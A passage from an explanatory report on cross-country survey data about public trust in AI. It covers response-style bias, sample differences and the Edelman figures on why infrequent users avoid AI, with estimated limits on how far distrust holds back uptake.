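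The most serious objection is that people in different countries answer surveys differently. Suppose 30% of people in one country choose one of the top four points on Edelman's scale and another 20% choose the point just below. If people in a second country hold the same opinions but habitually answer one point higher, Edelman would report that 50% of them trust AI instead of 30%. Chinese responses show signs of this habit. Among Chinese people who trusted AI, 85% also agreed that generative AI was being forced on them, a far higher share than among those who trusted AI in the other four countries.

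The samples also differ. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 87% of the Indian participants had a university degree, so they do not represent India's population well. The gap between emerging and advanced economies remained after adjusting for age and education, but people who join online survey panels may be unusual in other ways. Results for a single country can vary greatly between studies. Everett and colleagues cite a review that ranked Spain lowest in average trust, but Gillespie and colleagues found it to be one of the most trusting advanced economies.

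Part of the gap may have little to do with AI. Another survey, by Edelman (2026), measured average trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations, and found a score of 66 in developing countries and 49 in developed ones. That 17-point gap is close to the 18-point gap in trust in AI that Gillespie and colleagues found. A developer cannot remove a general difference like this by improving a product, whether it reflects real trust or habits in answering surveys.

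People may also have good reasons to trust the same product more in one country than in another. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers more in emerging economies because it fills gaps in services such as healthcare. Someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor might sensibly rely on a chatbot that a patient with a doctor nearby would ignore.

These comparisons of trust levels between countries don't show whether improving a product increases trust within each country. If an improvement raised trust from 32% to 37% in one country and from 67% to 72% in another, the gap between them would still be 35 points. Morning Consult found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose over a year in nearly every market. Improvements to the products could explain this, but people might also have grown used to them or seen more advertising.

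### How far distrust holds back uptake

The European Commission called lack of trust a main factor holding back the uptake of AI, and many people who rarely use AI would agree. Edelman asked people who used it less than once a month to choose one or more main reasons for not using it more. When it grouped the answers, it counted worries about personal data as a trust issue.

| Reasons for rarely using AI | Brazil | China | Germany | UK | US |
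|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust issues | 53% | 43% | 57% | 55% | 70% |
| No interest, need or opportunity | 33% | 40% | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| Discomfort, or not knowing where to start | 13% | 15% | 20% | 19% | 12% |

Edelman concluded that trust issues are a bigger obstacle than motivation or access, but British people mentioned a lack of interest, need or opportunity more often than trust issues. These answers also give a rough upper limit on the share of rare users who might start using AI regularly if their distrust disappeared. In Britain the limit is 40%, because the other 60% would still have no interest, need or opportunity. By the same reasoning, it is 45% in the United States and 44% in Germany. In Brazil and China the limits are 53% and 43%, the shares who mentioned trust at all. The true figures are probably lower, since some of these people had other reasons. But some people may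 say they have no need for AI because they do not trust it enough to imagine using it.

Distrust is therefore an obstacle for a substantial minority of people who rarely use AI, but it did not prevent rapid growth in use at work, even in countries where most people do not trust AI. Distrust probably matters more for tasks that people would have to hand over completely. Edelman asked whether people would be comfortable letting AI manage their finances, healthcare, major purchases or job search in the near future. About two-thirds or more of those who trusted AI said yes to each, compared with 11% to 16% of those who distrusted it. These answers are only predictions of how people would feel, and may not match what they would do. But the difference makes sense, because a person who lets an AI system spend her money cannot check the result before depending on it.
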